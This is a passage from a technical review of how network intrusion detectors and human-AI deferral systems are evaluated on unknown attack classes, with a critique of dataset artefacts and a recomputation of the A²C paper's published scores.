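XGBoost, like the random forest, is built from decision trees. Every detector caught distributed DoS, in which many machines attack at once, probably because ordinary DoS attacks were still in training. But when ordinary DoS was left out instead, the two neural networks missed about 96% of its flows, even though distributed DoS was in training.

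Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The transformer caught 88% of the botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The runs used different training flows and random starting points, so whether the detector catches a new attack can depend on chance. Zaro draws no conclusions about the botnet and web families because they have too few flows.

A high AUROC was again misleading. XGBoost had an AUROC of 95% on port scans but caught only 10% of them. Port scans generally scored higher than most harmless flows but lower than the oddest 1%. The threshold had to be above nearly all harmless flows, so it was above most port scans too.

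A threshold that flags 1% of harmless traffic still creates a lot of work for the people who check the alerts. The cleaned dataset has 1.43 million harmless flows from five days, so they would get about 14,000 false alarms. Goldschmidt and Chudá similarly warn that if there are 100 harmless flows for every attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless flows raises slightly more false alarms than true ones.

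The isolation forest beat the random forest on new attacks in NSL-KDD, but here it detected only 10.5% of the held-out flows, against the random forest's 76%. A detector trained only on harmless traffic therefore won't necessarily be better at finding new attacks. Zaro also tried a simple open-set method, which sorts flows into classes and flags those it can't confidently classify as harmless. It raised XGBoost's average from 40% to 53%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the small botnet family, and lowered the random forest's from 76% to 67%.

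Zaro repeated the main test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset from a different network. On held-out families, the random forest averaged 83%, XGBoost 71% and the convolutional network 29%. The gap between known and unknown attacks remained, but it was much smaller for the tree methods.

### Learning from known attacks without overfitting to them

An ordinary two-class neural network learns what harmless traffic and known attacks look like. A new attack may resemble neither, and the network can easily classify it as harmless. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, built a detector called CLAD to try to avoid this. It maps each traffic flow to a point on a sphere. Training pulls the harmless flows together and pushes the known attacks away from them, but doesn't pull the attacks towards each other. CLAD then scores a new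 flow by its distance from the centre of the harmless flows.

CLAD was tested on Lycos2017, another corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The test held out SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web request, and Heartbleed, which exploits a bug in encryption software to read a server's memory. CLAD's average AUROC was 99.99% on the known attacks and 99.7% on the held-out ones, compared with 99.96% and 53% for an ordinary neural network.

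That 53% is the average of 99.6% for SQL injection and 7% for Heartbleed. An AUROC of 7% means the network nearly always rated a Heartbleed flow as less suspicious than a harmless one. SQL injection was probably easy to detect because the training data still included two other kinds of web attack.

These results are based on very few attacks. Zaro excluded Heartbleed because the corrected data contained only 11 such flows, and SQL injection is about as rare. Even CLAD would create a lot of work, because to catch 95% of the Heartbleed flows it would have to flag 0.7% of the harmless ones. The test half of Lycos2017 has more than 500,000 harmless flows, so CLAD would raise over 3,600 false alarms for perhaps a dozen attack flows.

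Wilkie and colleagues also compared six methods for open-set recognition. The methods' accuracies on the known classes were all between 99.5% and 99.8%, but their AUROCs for unknown attacks ranged from 57% to 97%. In the image benchmarks, accuracy on known classes predicted performance on unknown ones fairly well, but it can't predict much here because all the accuracies are nearly perfect.

The RPM-Net experiment on CIC-IDS2017 had a similar result. A plain softmax classifier scored 99.96% on the known classes in F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), but its AUROC on the unknown classes was only 71%. RPM-Net scored 99.87% and 96%. A third method, EVM, matched RPM-Net's AUROC, but with unknown attacks as the positive class, its area under the precision-recall curve was only 30%, compared with 65% for RPM-Net. This area is more sensitive than AUROC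 to false alarms when unknown attacks are rare, so it better indicates how many alerts would be worth an analyst reading.

### Holding out all denial-of-service attacks

In *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), Tran, Sander and colleagues removed every DoS attack from the training data of CIC-IDS2017. Their system, ODXU, classifies single packets instead of flows. A neural network compresses each packet's contents into 12 numbers, which XGBoost uses to predict a class. The researchers call the system neurosymbolic because XGBoost's trees amount to if-then rules. ODXU then estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and flags the packets with the most uncertain predictions as possible unknowns.

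When all the attacks were in the training data, ODXU's accuracy was 97%. When DoS was held out, the best of five uncertainty measures separated DoS packets from known traffic with an AUROC of 74.5%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of known packets, that measure caught only 14.5% of the DoS packets. A much simpler measure, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, had a lower AUROC (71%) but caught 21%, the most of the five.

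The second dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, had only one held-out attack, Slowloris, which ties up a server by keeping many connections open. Several flooding attacks stayed in training. ODXU was 98% accurate when trained on all classes. The best measure for detecting Slowloris had an AUROC of 94% and caught 59% of its packets at a 5% false alarm rate. This split may have been easier than the first because it held out one attack instead of a whole family, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

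The known part of each test contained one misclassified packet for every five correctly classified ones, a far higher share of errors than ODXU normally makes. Some of the "false alarms" were therefore packets that ODXU had misclassified and that a person would have wanted to review.

Counting packets also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. Tran and colleagues list 41,283 Heartbleed packets in CIC-IDS2017, while Zaro's version has 11 Heartbleed flows. Thousands of packets from a few connections contain much less variety than the same number of independent attacks.

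### Duplicates, simulated traffic and wrong labels

KDD'99 is based on a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base, attacked it many times and recorded nine weeks of traffic. In a well-known critique from 2000, John McHugh objected that nobody had shown the simulated traffic resembled real traffic.

An especially bad artefact in the DARPA data involves the time-to-live value, a number in every packet that each router on its route lowers by one. *KDD Cup 1999*, a catalogue entry for KDD'99 by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, reports that this value alone was often enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic. The value reflects the sender's settings and distance from the target, so a detector could do well without learning anything about attacks. KDD'99 leaves this field out but still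 describes the same simulated traffic.

KDD'99 also has a very large number of duplicate records. According to Fraunhofer FKIE, these bias training towards the most frequent records and, in the test set, favour detectors that happen to recognise those records. DoS attacks make up 71% of the test set, so a detector could miss every other kind of attack and still have high accuracy. NSL-KDD removes the duplicates.

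Newer datasets have the same problem. Zaro removed about 385,000 of the 2.1 million flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017, almost all of them exact duplicates. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used the same corrected data without removing these flows, so comparing the two papers' class counts shows which classes contained the duplicates. Port scans and infiltration attacks together had 230,869 flows before the removal and 7,731 after it. They make up 46% of all attack flows in Campos's version, so an overall score depends heavily on one very repetitive kind of attack.

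The original CIC-IDS2017 also has wrong labels, and the program that turned packets into flows cut some of the flows in the wrong places. In the same strict test, Campos's best F1 for separating attacks from harmless traffic was 60% on the original data and 95% on the corrected data. Some of this improvement probably comes from the repetitive scans. When Campos's detector had to identify the type of attack, it recognised none of the scans and infiltration attacks in the original data but most of them in the corrected data.

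Some attacks in the datasets seem to be detectable because of how they were simulated. Cross-site scripting plants malicious code in a web page, and analysts normally recognise it from the text of the web traffic. Flow records don't contain that text, yet Campos's detector caught a surprisingly large share of these attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Campos suspects that the simulation left traces in the timing or size of the flows. This explanation is untested, and the dataset has only 230 cross-site scripting flows. If Campos is right, the detector would probably miss the same attack from a different tool.

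### Random splits

A single attack campaign, such as an hour of password guessing, can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. If a researcher splits the flows at random, some of these go into the training set and others into the test set, so the detector only has to recognise flows that closely match those it was trained on.

Campos reproduced this common practice on the original CIC-IDS2017, with 70% of the flows for training and 30% for testing. The best F1 for separating attacks from harmless traffic was 99.7%. When Campos instead trained on all campaigns but one and tested on the one left out, the best F1 fell to 60%. The two experiments also used different decision tree settings and different proportions of harmless traffic in training, so the split may not explain the whole drop.

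Campos's strict test is partly a test on unknown attacks. All the DoS tools share one label, but each tool is a separate campaign, so the detector has to recognise attacks from a tool that was not in its training data.

Random splitting mostly inflates the scores on known attacks. When a researcher holds out a whole family, none of its flows can leak into training, so random splitting may make the gap between known and unknown attacks look larger than it is. Zaro's gap doesn't seem to depend much on random splitting. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier flows and tested them on later ones, they still caught at least 96% of the known attacks, and their averages on unknown families fell to between 18% and 70%.

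Moving a detector to a new network can hurt detection as much as a new kind of attack does. Campos trained a random forest on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which covers largely the same attack tools on a different network. It caught 68% of the attacks, and 40% when Campos swapped the two datasets. Zaro tested a random forest on the same network it was trained on, and it caught 76% of flows from attack families it had never seen. The two studies used different versions of the data and different thresholds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that testing on one network misses much of the difficulty of detecting attacks.

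### How one test machine can give an attack away

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examines CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 3.6 million flows from a laboratory network of connected devices. The dataset has seven kinds of attack. One is ARP spoofing, in which the attacker secretly relays traffic between other machines. The other six account for about 681,000 flows, 99.5% of which came from a single machine (192.168.8.120).

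If a researcher holds out SQL injection, trains a detector on the other attacks, and leaves the source address among the features, the detector can learn that traffic from 192.168.8.120 is usually an attack. Most of the SQL injection flows also come from that machine, so the detector catches them, and the researcher concludes that it can recognise an unknown attack. A rule that flagged everything from this address would catch 99.5% of the flows in the six kinds of attack, but an attacker could evade it by using another computer. Splitting the attacks by class doesn't prevent this problem, because the same machine appears on both sides of the split.

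Roy and Minu didn't hold out any classes, but their tests on known attacks show how much detectors can rely on such clues. In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through what look like ordinary lookups of website names. Three of the four models caught 28% of this traffic when given all the features except timestamps, but none of them caught any when given only the features that describe the traffic's behaviour.

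They conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address. This is plausible, but the behavioural features also leave out port numbers and application details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the address. Removing only the machines' addresses and hardware identifiers hardly changed the models' overall scores.

The time of recording was an even stronger clue. The experimenters recorded a large block of harmless traffic first, and then each kind of attack in its own period. LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, caught 36% of the ARP spoofing when it used behaviour alone and 99.5% when it also had the timestamps. The training and test flows came from separate recordings, so keeping recordings apart doesn't remove this shortcut. It could also help with a held-out attack, because a detector that treats all later traffic as suspicious would flag any attack from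 those days, along with some harmless flows.

LightGBM also looked better when the flows were split at random than when whole recordings were kept apart. The share of attacks it caught was 14 percentage points higher when the features included port numbers and application details, and 5 points higher when they described only behaviour.

Careful researchers delete addresses and timestamps, as Zaro did, but other traces of a machine can remain. Zaro kept the initial window size, for example, which sets how much data a computer will accept at once and varies between operating systems. A better test would launch the held-out attack from a machine that never appears in training. It would also help to check whether the detector flags harmless traffic from the attacker's machine.

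### The case for old benchmarks

Severo and colleagues accept that NSL-KDD doesn't represent current traffic, but they use it because its official files make clear which types of attack are new, and because many earlier studies used it. Goldschmidt and Chudá say that fair comparisons need fixed datasets, even though these become less realistic with age. Many datasets have no official training and test files, so researchers make their own splits and can't compare their results. For example, the four CIC-IDS2017 studies described above held out different attacks and used different versions of the data. Fraunhofer FKIE, however, recommends using NSL-KDD with reservations, if at all.

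This defence works best if the flaws in a dataset help all detectors about equally, and they may not. In Roy and Minu's experiments, LightGBM, a random forest and a neural network each had an average F1 of about 92.6% with behavioural features alone. With timestamps added, their scores were 99.3%, 97.4% and 84.1%. A researcher who left the timestamps in would have concluded that the tree methods were much better, when the main difference was how well each model used the recording schedule.

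An old benchmark is more useful for comparing one detector's results on known and unknown attacks. In NSL-KDD, for example, a random forest caught 76% of known attacks and 26% of unknown ones. Even then, the newer attacks in the 1998 simulation may have been harder to detect for reasons other than being new. Zaro also found worse results on unknown attacks in two much later datasets, which is some reassurance.

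## How is the split extended to cover what the human does not know?

The class splits described so far depend only on what the AI was trained on. Testing a human-AI team also requires a human, but trials with real people are slow and expensive, so many researchers write a program to simulate an expert. This simulated expert usually labels some classes correctly and guesses on the rest. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) combined a simulated expert with a classifier that was not trained on some of the classes. It also set aside a group of classes that were unknown to both.

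### Simulated experts defined by class

The paper cites Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) as a precedent for its simulated expert. Mozannar and Sontag wanted an expert whose strengths they could control. Their simulated expert labels every image from the first k classes of CIFAR-10 correctly. For any other image, it picks one of the ten labels at random, so it is right a tenth of the time on those images. With k = 5, it labels 55% of all images correctly.

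With an expert like this, the experimenter knows in advance which images the system should defer. For k = 5, they are the airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. Mozannar and Sontag could therefore compare the learned policy with the ideal one. With only 2,000 training images, their method got 70% of the test images right. An older method, which estimates the AI's confidence and the expert's confidence with two separate networks, got 62%.

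Later papers adopted the design. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) reused the same expert with k = 6. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) used two experts, one always right on classes 0 to 2 and the other on classes 3 to 5, with each guessing on all other classes. The trained system sent only 3% to 4% of the images in one expert's classes to the other expert and left 93% of the images from the four remaining classes to the classifier.

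Researchers were still using such experts in 2026, in more elaborate forms. In *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), each simulated "animal expert" is right 94% of the time on two of CIFAR-100's biological classes and 75% of the time on the others, and guesses on everything else. This is more realistic, since somebody who knows one kind of fish can often recognise another. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) builds three experts from human labels for CIFAR-10 images, then adds noise so that each is knowledgeable about only four classes, and none specialises in dogs.

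Some papers define the expert without reference to class. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives each expert the same success rate on every class, about 70% for the best one. Such an expert makes many mistakes, but they aren't concentrated in particular classes.

Mozannar and Sontag built a second expert from real people's labels in CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. This expert was right on 95% of the images overall, 91% of the cats and 98% of the horses. People find some classes harder than others, but they do better than guessing on all of these classes.

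In all these experiments the AI learned every class during training, so only the humans had classes they didn't know.

### Three groups of classes

Tariq and colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, designed A²C for security operations centres, where analysts deal with alerts from automated systems. They point out that most earlier methods assume either the human or the AI can reach the right decision, but both may fail against a new kind of attack.

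The extended split divides a dataset's classes into three groups. The AI trains only on group A. Group B is unknown to the AI but known to the human, and group C is unknown to both. The table shows the groups for CIFAR-10 and for KDD'99, an old collection of simulated network attacks.

| Group | Known to the AI | Known to the human | CIFAR-10 classes | KDD'99 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Depends on the setting | Airplane, bird, deer, frog, ship | Back, Land, Pod, Smurf, Teardrop |
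| B | No | Depends on the setting | Automobile, cat, dog | Buffer overflow, FTP write, password guessing, IMAP, IP sweep, Perl, port sweep, rootkit, Satan, Warezclient |
| C | No | No | Horse, truck | Load module, Multihop, Neptune, Nmap, Phf, Spy, Warezmaster |

Every case goes first to the rejector, a model trained on group A alone, which scores how well the case fits that group. If the score is above a threshold, the case goes to the classifier, which assigns it one of the group A labels. Otherwise it goes to the human expert, along with the reasons for the rejection, the classifier's probabilities and background material such as reports on current threats. An expert who still can't decide turns to the collaborator, an AI system that can run further analyses and suggest what to look at next. They exchange questions and results until the expert reaches a decision.

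The main experiment simulates three levels of human competence. One expert recognises only the classes in group A and another only those in group B, while the fully competent expert recognises both. None of them recognises group C. For those cases, Tariq and colleagues assumed that the expert and the collaborator would together solve 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. They call this the resolution rate. These are the scores with the fully competent expert:

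| Who decides | CIFAR-10 (%) | KDD'99 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 37.38 | 33.43 |
| Classifier and expert, no collaboration | 64.75 | 35.18 |
| With collaboration, 50% resolution rate | 72.99 | 65.71 |
| With collaboration, 75% resolution rate | 77.12 | 80.97 |
| With collaboration, 90% resolution rate | 79.59 | 90.13 |
| With collaboration, 100% resolution rate | 81.24 | 96.24 |

The paper names F1 as its main measure, but these scores behave like accuracy, the share of all test cases labelled correctly. The classifier labels 74.76% of the known CIFAR-10 images correctly. It cannot correctly label the unknown ones, which make up half of the test, so its overall score is half of 74.76%, or 37.38%.

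On KDD'99, deferring to the fully competent expert adds less than two points because group B makes up only 3% of the test set. Deferring to an expert who knows only group B slightly lowers the score, to 32.79%.

### Recomputing the scores

The paper gives no formula for its team scores, but its published figures are enough to reconstruct one. Let A, B and C be the three groups' shares of the test, a the classifier's accuracy on group A, p the rejector's accuracy and r the resolution rate. With the fully competent expert, the score is

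a·A·p + (B + C)(1 − p) + [B·p − C(1 − p)] + r[C·p − B(1 − p)].

For CIFAR-10, a is 0.7476, p is 0.9297, and the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a resolution rate of 100%, the four terms are 34.752, 3.515, 26.485 and 16.485 percentage points. They add up to 81.237, which rounds to the published 81.24%.

The formula also gives this expert's other scores to within about 0.01 points on all four of the paper's datasets (the other two are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST). Without the second term, it gives the scores for the expert who knows only group B, and without the third, those for the expert who knows only group A.

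Collaboration affects only the last term, which is proportional to r. It adds 16.5r points for CIFAR-10 and 61r points for KDD'99, whichever expert takes part. Tariq and colleagues chose the values of r, so they set the gain from collaboration rather than measured it. The abstract nevertheless presents the team's advantage over the AI alone as its most notable result.

They tried several rates because, as they acknowledge, the success of collaboration would depend on many factors and vary from person to person. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much a successful collaborator could help. But the lowest rate they tried was 50%, and the experiment provides no evidence that a real team would reach it.

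The simulation also assumes that the expert always knows when a case belongs to group C. A real person who had never seen a truck might confidently call it a car, and then would have no reason to consult the collaborator. If the expert mislabelled half of the group C cases like this, the resolution rate could not exceed 50%, however good the collaborator was. Mozannar and Sontag make a more pessimistic assumption here, which is that the expert gives a random label whenever it doesn't know the class.

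Some of the arithmetic is hard to justify. At a resolution rate of 100%, the formula reduces to p(a·A + B + C), which gives no credit for known images that the rejector sends to the expert by mistake. A fully competent expert would recognise those images. A direct count of correct answers would be

a·A·p + A(1 − p) + B·p + r·C·p.

For CIFAR-10, this gives 66.2% without collaboration and 84.8% at a resolution rate of 100%, so the published scores are slightly lower than their assumptions imply. The gain from collaboration is still proportional to r.

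The score also depends on the classifier. Tariq and colleagues deliberately used a simple network with two convolutional and two linear layers. Mozannar and Sontag mention a network that can reach 96% accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. If a were 0.96, the published score without collaboration would rise by almost 10 points, which is more than collaboration adds at a resolution rate of 50%.

### Where the rejector's accuracy comes from

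The values of p are doubtful as well. Tariq and colleagues say they trained the rejectors on group A, and they report the results as accuracies. For CIFAR-10 they chose the UniAD detector from *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022). That paper tested UniAD with the same five known classes and reported an AUROC of 93.0%, along with 77.1% and 85.3% for two other detectors. The accuracies in A²C for the same three detectors are 92.97%, 77.10% and 85.30%. The values of p are therefore probably AUROCs, although A²C doesn't say so.

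The formula uses the AUROC as p, which it treats as both the share of known images that the rejector accepts and the share of unknown images that it rejects. But an AUROC isn't the share of correct decisions at any one threshold. If the scores of known and unknown images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 93% could get about 85% of each kind right at a single threshold. With p = 0.85, the top CIFAR-10 score would be about 74% instead of 81%.

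For Fashion-MNIST, the figure may come from an unusually easy split. *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested detectors on the different ways of choosing five known classes out of ten. One detector, DeepSVDD, had an average AUROC of 72.69% across the splits and 92.79% on the best one. A²C also reports 92.79% as DeepSVDD's accuracy. A²C may use that best split, since four of its five known classes are similar garments (T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts). If it uses a different one, p is probably too high.

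The KDD'99 figure is the most questionable. A²C reports 96.41% accuracy for its chosen detector, MemAE. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019), which introduced MemAE, reports the same number as an F1 score, 0.9641. The figures for two other detectors match in the same way. In the 2019 experiment, MemAE learned from attacks, which it treated as the normal class, and had to pick out the other traffic. The rejector in A²C has to distinguish five kinds of attack from seventeen other kinds. If Tariq and colleagues reused the 2019 figure, they had no measurement of how well MemAE does this.

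### What the groups contain

The three KDD'99 groups have 284,257, 5,012 and 107,474 records. These totals exactly match the attack counts for the commonly used 10% version of KDD'99 in *Fast Feature Reduction in Intrusion Detection Datasets* (Parsazad, Saboori and Allahyar, 2013). By those counts, Neptune alone accounts for 107,201 of the records in group C, or 99.7%. The other six attacks have 273 records between them, and Spy has only two.

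The KDD'99 result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the team can recognise Neptune. If it recognised every other attack in group C but never Neptune, collaboration would add less than 0.2 points instead of 61.

Neptune is a strange choice for an attack that neither the AI nor the expert is supposed to know. *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020) describes it as a SYN flood, a denial-of-service attack in which the attacker asks a server to open many connections and never completes them. All five attacks in group A are also denial-of-service attacks, and Neptune is the only other one in this version of the dataset. The AI may still fail to recognise it, as Zaro's neural networks failed on a held-out family that resembled one in their training data. But the expert can identify a port sweep and a rootkit, and an analyst who can do that would almost certainly know what a SYN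 flood is.

Tariq and colleagues assigned the attacks to groups at random. They noticed that the groups were very uneven and took the tiny gain from deferral as a reason to add the collaborative stage. If Neptune had been in group B, the same reasoning would have given them a reason to leave that stage out, because deferral alone would have scored about 97% by a direct count and collaboration could have added less than 0.2 points.

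They also left harmless traffic out of the experiment, reasoning that an earlier detector would pass only suspicious traffic to the rejector. This removes two of the main difficulties in detecting new attacks. The simulated analyst never has to handle a false alarm, and no attack gets past the earlier detector by looking normal.

The image groups are no more realistic. The fully competent CIFAR-10 expert knows cars but not trucks, and cats and dogs but not horses, although real people in the CIFAR-10H data recognised horses more reliably than cats. For MNIST, group A contains the even digits, group B contains 1, 3 and 5, and group C contains 7 and 9, so the expert can read a 5 but not a 7.

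One could defend these classes as placeholders for things people actually don't know, because the simulated expert doesn't use the images. Its contribution to the score depends only on group sizes and p, so swapping horses for cats would change nothing except perhaps the rejector's accuracy. For the same reason, the experiment provides no information about cases that are hard for both people and AI, such as how often more analysis would help the expert or lead to a wrong answer.

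### GPT-4 as the analyst

In a second experiment, a simulated analyst did discuss individual cases with a collaborator. Tariq and colleagues had separate instances of OpenAI's GPT-4 play three security analysts and a collaborator called SentinelBot, which could also run data analyses. The analysts were Jordan, with less than a year's experience; Alex, with one to three years; and John, with more than five.

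Each analyst discussed seven records with SentinelBot, one from each attack in group C. After each discussion, the analyst called the record an intrusion or normal, or advised caution. To simulate the three levels of competence, the experimenters supplied past data covering group A, group B or both. A correct answer scored one point and caution scored half a point. The table shows each total as a percentage of the seven possible points.

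| Analyst | Past data from group A (%) | From group B (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 42.9 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Alex | 42.9 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| John | 28.6 | 78.6 | 85.7 |

The paper's abstract reports the best result, 85.7%, as a detection success rate on unseen intrusions. This figure represents six points out of seven, which in all three cases came from five correct answers and two recommendations of caution. The analyst definitely identified five of the seven attacks, or 71%.

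Even that figure is weak evidence of skill, because all seven records were attacks. Calling every record an intrusion would have scored 100%, and always advising caution would have scored 50%. All three analysts scored below 50% with past data from group A only.

A preliminary test did include harmless traffic, but it had only four records: one ordinary and one rare example each of harmless traffic and intrusions. All three analysts recognised the ordinary harmless record and advised caution about the rare one. In one of the published conversations, Alex decides that a record is probably an intrusion partly because no past record has the same combination of attributes. This rule works very well when every case is an attack, but it could produce many false alarms on a real network, where much unusual traffic is harmless.

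The experiment can't show that collaboration helped with the unknown attacks either, because the paper reports no results for SentinelBot or the analysts working alone on those seven records. The preliminary test provides some evidence, since SentinelBot got one of the four records right alone and three right when working with Alex or John.

It is also doubtful that the attacks were unknown to GPT-4, because both KDD'99 and NSL-KDD may have been in its pretraining data. Leaving an attack out of the past data doesn't remove anything GPT-4 had already learned about it. In another published conversation, Alex asks about known attack patterns that resemble the case, and SentinelBot suggests five possibilities from its general knowledge.

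However, the low scores with group A data suggest that GPT-4 wasn't simply recalling the right answers. The scores rose when the analysts had data from group B, which contains the same broad types of attack as most of group C. Nmap, for example, is a probe like the port sweep, and Warezmaster is a remote-to-local attack like Warezclient. The analysts may have done better because they could compare the new records with similar attacks. Chance could also explain part of the improvement, because a single answer changes the score by 14 percentage points.

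The 85.7% can't be used to justify the resolution rates in the main experiment. The GPT-4 analysts only had to tell attacks from normal traffic, whereas the classifier in the main experiment had to name the class. The main experiment also weights attacks by their number of records, so Neptune makes up nearly all of the score there, compared with one seventh in the GPT-4 test.

Tariq and colleagues reply to some of these objections in the paper. They say their main aim was to show that collaborative exploration is feasible in a simulated environment, and that they planned to replace the GPT-4 analysts with human experts. They also say nobody had compared these simulated analysts with people doing the same tasks. They kept the number of records small so that one of them could read all 75 conversations.

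The GPT-4 experiment is more informative as a feasibility study than the main one. It shows that a language model can examine a record, respond to an analyst's questions and help reach a decision in under five minutes. The claims about improved performance need evidence from people. The 2024 preprint discussed here includes no real-world cybersecurity studies, but the version a journal accepted in 2025 does, according to CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate trial, run by some members of the group, in which 24 people looked for intrusions with GPT-4 as their assistant.

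## Can a system learn unknown classes from the people who label them?

In the A²C experiments, the AI did not learn from the human's answers, so it would still have tried to defer a cat even after an expert had identified many others. A real team could train the AI on the labels that people give to deferred cases. The class would then no longer be unknown, and a good score might mean only that the AI had learned it. It therefore matters whether an experiment tests the team before anyone has labelled an example of the class (first contact) or after people have labelled some (adaptation).

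### Artificial experts

In *Improving the Efficiency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Jakubik, Weber and colleagues (2023) built a system that trains a separate classifier, which they call an artificial expert, for each new group of classes. Training the original network on the new classes alone would make it much worse at the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and retraining it on all the data each time would take a lot of computation.

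The original network, called the general model, was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The unknown classes came from three other datasets: SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Images from both known and unknown classes arrived over 30 steps. A program simulated the human and labelled every image correctly, unlike the simulated experts defined by class.

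When an image arrives, a detector checks whether it resembles the general model's training data. If it does, the general model labels it. Otherwise, each artificial expert's own detector checks whether the image resembles that expert's training data. If exactly one expert's detector finds a match, that expert labels the image. If none does, or more than one does, the human labels it and either assigns it to an existing expert or starts a new one. For example, the human would label a handwritten 7 if both the MNIST and SVHN detectors found a match. An artificial expert joins the system only after it reaches 95% accuracy on a held-out set of the human's labels.

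The researchers tried two standard detectors, ODIN and one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, given how much the features normally vary. They also tried a gating model, a network trained on the human's labels to pick the right expert directly. They scored each system by its utility, which is its accuracy minus half the share of images the human reviews. The weight of one half comes from an earlier paper.

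| System | Share reviewed by the human | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human review | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Artificial experts, ODIN | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Artificial experts, Mahalanobis | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Artificial experts, gating model | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The first row describes the system at step 1, before it had any artificial experts. The other rows come from a test after all 30 steps, when the artificial experts had trained on human labels for the same three datasets. The comparison therefore measures adaptation. It leaves out the human's work during the 30 steps, and the paper doesn't report how many images that work involved.

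The test set also seems to have contained very few known images. In the first row, the simulated human, who is always right, reviewed 73% of the images. Overall accuracy was 75%, so the general model must have correctly labelled only about 2% of the images. Jakubik and colleagues also report a utility of 0.51 for a system that sends the human every unknown image and no others. If the general model was right on 95% of known images, about 98% of the test images would have to be unknown to produce that utility. A human who labelled every image without AI would score 0.50, so even perfect deferral could raise utility by only about 0.01 on this test.

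The gating model had the best utility but would probably cope worst with another new dataset. The researchers acknowledge that it can't direct images from a new class correctly until the human has labelled enough of them. But by the end it sent the human almost no images, so the human would have had little chance to notice a new class. The two detectors kept sending images to the human, which lowered their utility but made them quicker to adapt.

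Another experiment split CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, so that unknown trucks and horses resembled known cars and deer. The system with a single artificial expert again had higher utility than ordinary review and even perfect deferral. But here too, the artificial expert had already learned the "unknown" classes from the human.

### Measuring both stages

An experiment can report separately how a system performs when it first encounters an unknown class and how it performs after adapting. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini trained a classifier on photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on those classes plus airplanes, giraffes and clocks. The human input came from captions that people had written for the COCO photographs.

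The method looks for images that the classifier labels confidently but wrongly. For each confidently labelled image, the method makes two lists of similar images, one based on the classifier's features and one based on the words in the captions. If the lists differ a lot, the classifier has probably mislabelled the image. In each round, the method adds 100 of the most suspicious images to the training data, labelling each with the object that its captions mention most.

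In the first round, the classifier got 94% of the images from the known classes right and, inevitably, none of the 529 from the missing classes. After one batch of new labels it got 18% of the missing classes right, and after four batches 74%. Overall accuracy rose from 46% to 83%, while accuracy on the original classes fell by only about one percentage point. This version added images only from the three missing classes, so someone had to know which classes those were. A version without that information needed nine batches to reach 82%.

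The labels also made the remaining mistakes easier to catch. At first, the classifier's average confidence was 0.79 when it mislabelled an image from a missing class, compared with 0.68 when it mislabelled one from a known class. Its confidence when mislabelling images from missing classes fell significantly over the next two rounds. A rejector could therefore start to benefit from human labels well before the classifier has learned the new classes.

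However, the human effort was much greater than 100 labels per round. To find the images to label, the method used five captions for each of about 1,000 images in every round.

### Setting the threshold from human labels

Human labels can also improve the rejector without teaching the AI any new classes. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) use these labels to adjust the rejector's threshold while the system is running. They aim to accept at most 5% of unknown inputs while sending the human as few known inputs as possible. A common alternative is to fix the threshold in advance so that it accepts 95% of known inputs, but they note that in one benchmark this let through 60% to 96% of the unknown ones.

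At the start, the threshold is so high that the human labels everything. Once the system has enough labels to lower the threshold safely, the human labels every rejected input and a random fifth of the accepted ones.

The system has to sample accepted inputs because its dangerous errors are among them. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.90 while 1,000 unknown images arrive. Of these, 960 score below the threshold and go to the human. The other 40 are accepted, so the true error rate is 4%. If the human labelled only rejected images, the system would record no errors. If the human also labelled a one-fifth sample of the accepted images, they would find about 8 of the 40 errors. Simply dividing those 8 by the 968 labelled images would give an error rate of 0.8%, which is still far too low.

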